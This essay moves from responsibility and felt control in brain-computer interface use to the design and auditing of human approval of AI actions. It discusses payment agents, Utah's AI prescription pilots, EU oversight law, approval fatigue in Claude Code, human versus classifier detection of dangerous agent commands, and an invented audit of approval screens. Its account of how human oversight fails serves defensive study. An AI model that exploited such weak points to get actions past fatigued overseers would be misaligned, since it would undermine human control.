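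Steinert and colleagues suggest extending the definition to "mental acts that produce an effect in the external world", but they see a danger in this. If someone foresees that their sexual fantasies will distress a person who knows about them, the new definition might make the fantasies themselves punishable. Users of these interfaces would also lose some freedom of thought, because the law would forbid them to think certain things while connected.

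*Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* states that users are legally responsible under present law for misconduct through an interface. Its disagreement with Steinert and colleagues may matter less in practice than it seems, because they accept that users might be liable for carelessly using a device whose effects they could foresee, or for failing to stop it.

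Their account of control is useful beyond brain-computer interfaces. They distinguish executory control, the power to start a movement, from guidance control, the power to change it while it is under way, and veto control, the power to stop it. In their view, a movement can be the user's action if the user had executory or guidance control, but veto control alone is not enough. The bookkeeper who clicks "Approve" has executory control over whether the money goes out. A supervisor who can only halt payments that an agent sends by itself has veto control. On this account, the payments are not the supervisor's actions, though the supervisor may still have to answer for failing to stop one.

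If a device takes over and hands back control without any signal, its users may not know which parts of a movement were theirs, so they cannot reliably testify about it. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* draws on two conditions for an intentional action. The person's intention must accurately represent the movement, and the person must control how it unfolds. A success fabricated by the device can meet the first condition but fail the second. The user wanted exactly that movement, so it is easy to claim as their own, but they did not guide it.

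Rainey and colleagues compare two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they did not mean to. Sam used his own arm, and his excuse is hard to believe because people control their arms so well. Bob used a robotic arm that responds when he vividly imagines a movement. His excuse deserves consideration because he might have imagined the punch without deciding to throw it, or the decoder might have misread another signal.

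Poor control can also increase Bob's responsibility. He knows that the arm sometimes moves when he does not want it to, so using it near other people could be reckless. Rainey and colleagues resolve this tension by asking why the person uses the device. In their example, Nina needs a brain-controlled wheelchair for everyday life, while Rick drives one for fun. If each accidentally hits a bystander, Rick deserves more blame because he had no need to take the risk.

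Needing the chair is a good reason to tolerate some risk, but it does not determine who is responsible for every accident. Rainey and colleagues hold that Nina is blameless if the chair malfunctioned, but responsible if she failed to allow for the chance of hitting someone. An investigator would therefore need to know how the accident happened as well as why she uses the chair.

*Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that people can judge users without first knowing whether the device decoded their intentions correctly, and recommends treating the interface like any other complex tool. This works well for recklessness, since a driver who knows that the brakes are faulty is culpable for setting off, whatever later happens inside the brakes. The approach is less suited to deciding whether a user meant to hurt someone, because the recording of the user's brain signals may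 be one of the few pieces of evidence besides the user's word.

Luck complicates Bob's case further. Two people might imagine throwing the same punch in an argument without deciding to do it, but only the one with the robotic arm would hurt anybody. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that users may seem to deserve more blame and punishment than other people because of factors beyond their control. Bob's responsibility should therefore depend on how he used and supervised the arm, not merely on having had the thought.

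Users and outsiders seem to judge responsibility differently. The journal editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey by Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues that found strong support for holding users responsible for what they do through these devices. Another study by the same group found that users tend to deny responsibility for failed or harmful actions. One reason may be that the output in an accident usually doesn't match what the user had in mind. In the interviews in *What is it like to use a BCI?*, users felt they had produced the output when it matched what they had in mind.

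### Two tempting inferences

Feeling no control over an action does not show that a person is blameless. The person may have had control without feeling it. Participants in Evans and colleagues' study often denied control over a cursor that was following their brain signals after a delay. Someone who had no control at the time can also be to blame for giving it up earlier, as Rick may be for taking the wheelchair into a crowd.

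A person's feeling that they did not author an action can still support an excuse if it rests on a reasonable belief that they had no control. Suppose a driver could have overridden a car's steering, but the manual wrongly said this was impossible. The driver reasonably believed the manual, so had no reason to try. A vague sense of having been a passenger would not be enough.

A feeling of control is also an unreliable reason to accept blame. People steering a cursor with a joystick felt about as much in control as usual when a computer did 90 per cent of the work. The woman who apologised for the spilled tea sincerely believed she was to blame, but she was wrong. An investigator who accepts such a confession may stop looking for the fault that caused the accident, and it could then happen again.

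A false belief in one's own control can still be relevant to blame. If Bob deliberately tries to punch Alex, and a malfunction moves the arm at the same moment, Bob did not cause the injury, but people can blame him for trying to. A driver who stopped watching the road because the car's assistance made driving feel easy may also be partly at fault, but less so if the manufacturer encouraged the driver's confidence.

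### When a self-report should count

People are usually the best source on what they intended, what they believed the machine would do and what they noticed. Investigators need this information to judge knowledge and intention, and logs seldom contain it. But a reliable log should outweigh a person's own report of whether they caused a movement or how much the machine helped.

If the log is incomplete, an investigator can estimate how strongly a person's claim of control suggests that they had it. In Evans and colleagues' study, participants claimed control 84 per cent of the time when the cursor responded to them and 39 per cent of the time when it moved randomly. A claim was therefore 0.84 / 0.39 ≈ 2.2 times as likely when control was genuine as when it was not, and a denial was 0.16 / 0.61 ≈ 0.26 times as likely. The investigator can multiply the prior odds that the person had control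 by the ratio for their answer to get the updated odds.

| Chance that the user caused the movement, before asking | After "I did it" | After "I did not" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% |

If the user causes nine in ten of a device's movements, the user probably caused the movement in question even if they sincerely deny it. These rates come from small groups using one kind of interface, so an investigator should measure them again for the device involved, preferably with the same user. The test should include movements that went wrong. People usually denied moving Evans and colleagues' reversed cursor even though they were controlling it, so a denial after an accident may be even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

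A person's account of their own authorship deserves more weight if they gave it before learning the outcome or seeing the log, and had nothing to gain from their answer. It deserves less if an interviewer had already told them that a human approved the action, or if their job depends on what they say. A statement against the person's own interest is more likely to be sincere, but it can still be wrong, as it was for the woman with the robotic arm. Before treating "it was my fault" as a finding, an investigator should ask which decision the person means and whether they had the power and information to make it differently.

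## Designing and checking human approval of AI actions

A firm that wants its bookkeeper to oversee a payment agent can have her choose the details of each payment, approve or refuse the agent's draft, watch the agent work and stop it if necessary, or review the payments afterwards. Only the first three are human-in-the-loop arrangements, in which a person must act, approve or be able to intervene before an AI system's action takes effect.

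### What a person can claim under each arrangement

If a bookkeeper chooses the account, amount and date of a payment, she can truthfully say that she decided them. If she approves a draft written by an AI system, she decides whether the payment goes out, but she controls its details only if she can see and change them.

Being able to stop an agent is of little use without enough time to check its actions. Suppose the agent displays each payment for two seconds before sending it, and the bookkeeper needs 20 seconds to compare the account number with the invoice. She can stop any payment, but she would catch a wrong one only by luck. Once the money has been sent, she can claim as her own only what she does next, such as noticing the error and getting the money back.

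A pilot in Utah moves physicians from approving an AI system's prescriptions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state has approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and clinical data to select from preapproved topical treatments. In the first stage (100 patients), a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second (500 patients), the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

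In the first stage, the physician can say that she approved the prescription and could have stopped it, but not that she devised the treatment. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, she would change fewer than four of the first 100 prescriptions. Some of that agreement may have been deference if the clinicians saw the recommendation before they formed a view.

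In the second stage, the prescription goes out before the physician sees it, so she did not authorise it. She can claim to have checked it within about a day, and she is answerable if she leaves a bad prescription in place. Once weekly sampling begins, she may never see most prescriptions. If she reviewed a tenth of them (an invented figure), a patient's wrong prescription would have a 90 per cent chance of going unreviewed by any physician. She can claim to monitor how often the system goes wrong, but not to have overseen that patient's treatment.

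The early stages are also too short to rule out rare errors. If a physician checks n prescriptions and finds no errors, the highest error rate p still plausible at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This rate is about 3 per cent after 100 prescriptions and about 0.6 per cent after 500.

In another Utah pilot, a system from the company Legion renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. However, a physician who approved every request without reading it would also produce perfect agreement.

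Before Nolla Health's pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This weakens review if physicians had been reading every prescription carefully. But if they had been approving them with little scrutiny, a careful review of one in ten could find more errors.

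In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health accepts full responsibility for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not exclude its legal liability for harm that the system's outputs cause. The physician therefore does not have to answer for everything, which makes it harder for the company to use the physician as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

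### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, a class that includes many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside it. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

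- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

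None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were late. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that already need safety approval under the laws listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028.

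Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider might try to satisfy the article's provision on automation bias with a training slide, but Inoue and colleagues' study suggests that people can know about a machine's influence and still misjudge it. People can also rely on a system too little, as the students in Douer and Meyer's study did with the strong detector. A firm therefore needs to test what its overseers do, even if they know about automation bias.

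### How often people approve without checking

The best current figures on how often people approve AI actions come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and a later Anthropic announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives 97 per cent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

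People who check carefully may still have a high approval rate. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe and useful, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. Including commands that a reviewer ought to refuse would test whether people are checking.

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands when approving AI actions, according to the developer site Hyrax. Testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous ones, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline during the session.

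The decline in the testers' performance is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, unless the later commands were also harder to judge. A fair comparison with the classifier must also count the safe commands it blocks, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which the classifier replaces most requests for permission. But even if people had caught twice the reported share of dangerous commands, they would still have let through nearly three in four.

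Many users choose to stop approving each step. New users let Claude Code run without approval requests in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber reports that the figure is over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Some users may have learned when they can trust the agent, and others may be tired of approving requests.

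### Control before the agent acts

A specific instruction, such as "pay each invoice to the account on file", settles details the agent would otherwise choose. In Didion and colleagues' ghost game, people mostly claimed the movement as their own only when they had chosen its direction, so specific instructions may make judgements of authorship more accurate. They may also affect behaviour, since people in Köbis and colleagues' study were honest far more often when they had to write explicit rules than when they could set a vague goal.

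But specific instructions take longer to write, and they can be wrong in cases nobody foresaw. If a supplier changes banks, an agent following the rule about the account on file will send the money to the old account. The bookkeeper should also specify when the agent must stop and ask, such as when the account number on the invoice differs from the one on file.

Alternatively, the agent can ask about whatever the user left open. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) built a tool that does this before making images, stories and videos. Each question has three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button. The tool also draws a diagram of the planned scene, with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things the AI added. Users can edit both. The idea is that people who first see a finished picture tend to adjust it instead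 of working out what they wanted.

Eight people from the researchers' own institution tried the tool for half an hour and rated it on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change.

| What participants rated | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control over the process | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship (willingness to claim public credit) | 2.75 |

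All eight participants said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did. But one, who had picked from a list of options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew whether it was what they had wanted. Another said that the tool's notifications took them out of a creative frame of mind.

The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, so these ratings are little more than a reason to run a proper experiment. Wang and Pushkarna also measured only what people felt. Someone could answer ten questions, feel very much in charge and still have settled only a small part of a detailed picture, because each question with five answers supplies at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. The same method is more promising for payments, because a payment has few details. If the agent asks, "This invoice gives a new account number. Which account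 should I use?", the answer settles the one detail that went wrong for the bookkeeper.

### Changes to the approval step

A designer can have the bookkeeper mark the invoice "pay" or "hold" before she sees the agent's recommendation. She cannot be deferring to the agent when she gives that first answer, and the log would record what she would have done alone. An investigator needs that record to tell whether an error was avoidable.

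An approver who must judge each invoice before seeing the agent's advice does the whole job again, which removes most of the reason for having an agent. She may also stick to her first answer, which makes the results worse if the system is better than she is. A reasonable compromise is to hide the advice on a random 5 per cent of invoices and send an invoice to a second person when the two answers differ.

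Designers can also require people to give a reason for each approval. None of the studies described here tested whether this makes people catch more errors, and it may not, because a bookkeeper who has to write a reason 200 times a day will soon paste in "matches invoice", or have an AI write it. It works better to ask for something she can supply only by looking at the invoice, such as the last four digits of the account number. This takes a few seconds, and the software can check her answer. If the approval screen already shows the digits, she will copy them from there.

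The evidence is somewhat better for asking people to approve fewer, more important things. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for single steps, according to Hyrax. This suggests that they read the plans. However, they may often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

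A person who approves only the plan cannot catch errors that arise while the agent carries it out, so something else has to check the steps. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. If people reviewed everything the classifier let through and caught 13.6 per cent of the remaining dangerous commands, about 9.5 per cent (0.11 × 0.864) would still get past both. This small gain would require a great many interruptions, which also appear to reduce output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more finished code changes, although keener users may have been the first to adopt it.

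This is a reason to let small payments to established accounts go through after an automatic check, and to ask the bookkeeper only about new accounts, changed accounts and large sums. Somebody still has to review a sample of the automatic payments, because a fraudster who learns the limit will send invoices just below it.

### Marking and recording the machine's part

People often fail to notice a machine's corrections, and nearly all the students in Wen and colleagues' study missed them. A designer can mark each correction, for example with a dashboard light that comes on whenever a car's system changes the driver's steering, or by colouring every field that an agent inferred instead of copying from the invoice. Too many marks will clutter the screen, and people will learn to ignore them. Marks may also make people feel less in control, but if the machine was doing most of the work, that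 feeling is more accurate.

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built a writing tool that suggested at most one sentence when a writer asked for help. The suggestion appeared in grey and turned black if the writer accepted it. The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. For half of the participants, the AI imitated a sample of their own writing.

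Participants felt less ownership of the text when they had help, by about 1.0 point out of 7 for the proposal and 0.85 for the cover letter, while their workload fell by about 0.9 points. The email was always the unassisted task, so part of these differences may come from the kind of text. Everyone who used the AI saw the grey suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether the marking made people's judgements more accurate. Accepted text turned black, so the finished document did not show which words came from the AI. In Zindulka and colleagues' study, people claimed many of a chatbot's ideas as their own a week later, which suggests that writers need the marking after they accept the text.

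A contribution record solves that problem. For payments, this is the log that an investigator would use. For text, it would store each suggestion and whether the writer accepted it. It is the only measure on this list that still helps after everyone has forgotten what happened. However, it also lets an employer monitor every click, and staff who know this may open invoices only so that the log shows they did. Firms can reduce this problem by letting only investigators see individual records and giving managers only totals.

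### Felt control without real control

The most troubling result in the writing study is that writers felt more ownership of the text when the suggestions imitated their style, even though they had written less of it. These suggestions raised felt ownership by about 0.43 points, recovering nearly half of what had been lost, and raised the share of AI text that writers took into their documents by about 5 percentage points.

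This effect may be harmless in a cover letter, since a writer can reasonably feel attached to a letter that sounds like them, but it is dangerous in oversight. People who feel in control have less reason to look for faults or ask for better tools. Their own input can get worse without their noticing, as seems to have happened to the joystick users in Ueda and colleagues' study. Managers may also drop other safeguards when they hear that staff feel in control.

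Hougaard and colleagues recommend fabricated successes only for exercises in which the patient's goal is already known. An approval step, by contrast, is meant for cases where the person should disagree with the machine's proposal, so a design that hides disagreement defeats its purpose.

People who feel more in control may also feel more responsible and check more carefully, but this improves oversight only if they can detect and stop errors. A bookkeeper approving a payment needs to see the account number and be able to refuse the payment. If she can't see the number, extra care won't help her find an error in it. Designers should therefore give people the means to detect and stop errors first, and then measure whether a change that raises felt control also raises the number of errors they catch.

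### An audit of a payment agent

Suppose a firm with ten bookkeepers tests three versions of its approval screen. The figures here are invented. The first version shows a one-line summary, and the bookkeeper has to click to see the invoice. The second shows the same summary but adds reassuring messages. Its button reads "Pay as I decided", and a note afterwards reads "You paid this invoice". The third shows the account number from the agent's draft next to the one on the invoice.

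With each screen, the bookkeepers handle 1,000 ordinary invoices. The agent recommends paying 800 of them and holding 200. The auditors add 40 invoices that the agent recommends paying to the wrong account. The bank's software blocks these payments whatever the bookkeepers click. The bookkeepers know that auditors sometimes plant errors, but not when.

| Measure | Summary only | Reassuring messages | Numbers side by side |
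|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended payments approved | 98% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Planted errors caught | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Median time per decision | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Entropy share | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Claimed share of payment details | 30% | 45% | 8% |
| Actual share of payment details | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The approval rates and entropy shares leave out the planted errors, which would distort them. When the bookkeepers saw only the summary, they refused 16 of the 800 payments that the agent recommended and released 10 of the 200 that it recommended holding. Knowing the agent's recommendations reduced the uncertainty about their decisions from 0.734 bits to 0.170 bits, so their entropy share was 0.170 / 0.734 ≈ 0.23.

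For the last two rows, the auditors took 100 payments per screen and asked the bookkeepers right after each click who or what had chosen the amount, the account and the date, which gave 300 details per screen. According to the log, the bookkeepers had entered or changed 12 of these with each screen. They said they had chosen 90 with the summary only, 135 with the reassuring messages and 24 with the numbers side by side, so they over-claimed by 26, 41 and 4 percentage points.

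Only the planted errors clearly separate the third screen from the other two. The approval rates are so similar that an auditor who looked only at them would conclude that the three screens work about equally well, and the entropy shares are also close. Real errors are rare, so even a bookkeeper who checks every payment agrees with the agent nearly all the time.

The times help to explain why. In a trial run, a careful colleague needed 25 seconds to open an invoice and compare the account numbers. The bookkeepers typically took 4 seconds, so they cannot have done this for most payments. With the numbers side by side, they took 5 seconds longer per decision, or about 14 hours longer for 10,000 invoices. If one in 500 of those invoices has a wrong account number, the bookkeepers would miss about 17 of the 20 errors with the summary and about 4 with the new screen.

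This estimate is probably optimistic. Planted errors made up nearly 4 per cent of the invoices, about 19 times the assumed rate of real ones, and people who keep finding errors may look harder. The auditors should spread the planted errors over several months. They also need to plant more errors, because finding 32 out of 40 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 65 to 90 per cent.

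### Results that should fail the design

The firm should choose its limits before it sees the results. It should reject a design before any bookkeeper tries it if a refusal does not stop the payment, or if the screen gives the bookkeeper no practical way to see a detail she is supposed to check.

After that, the share of planted errors caught should count most. The minimum acceptable share depends on what a missed error costs. If this firm requires 75 per cent, the summary fails by a wide margin, with or without the reassuring messages. The side-by-side screen passes provisionally, pending a larger test to confirm that the true rate is high enough. The auditors should also compare the start and end of each session. A design should fail if it shows a fall like the one from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test, even if the average is acceptable, because the last payments of the day are as likely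 to be wrong as the first. Shorter sessions might prevent such a decline.

Reviewers should fail a design for short decision times only if the bookkeepers also miss errors, since someone who knows a supplier's account number by heart may need very little time. Similarly, they should not fail a design for a 98 per cent approval rate or a low entropy share if people catch the errors they should.

The firm should reject any change that, like the reassuring messages, makes bookkeepers claim more authorship without catching more errors or contributing more. Over-claiming also matters in a design that otherwise passes, because the bookkeepers' statements would mislead an investigator. The firm should therefore keep the contribution record and rely on it for questions about who chose what.

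If bookkeepers catch few planted errors and their decisions almost always match the agent's advice, the approval step adds very little protection. A firm that cannot improve the step should replace it with an automatic check and a careful review of a sample, and should stop recording the payments as approved by a person.
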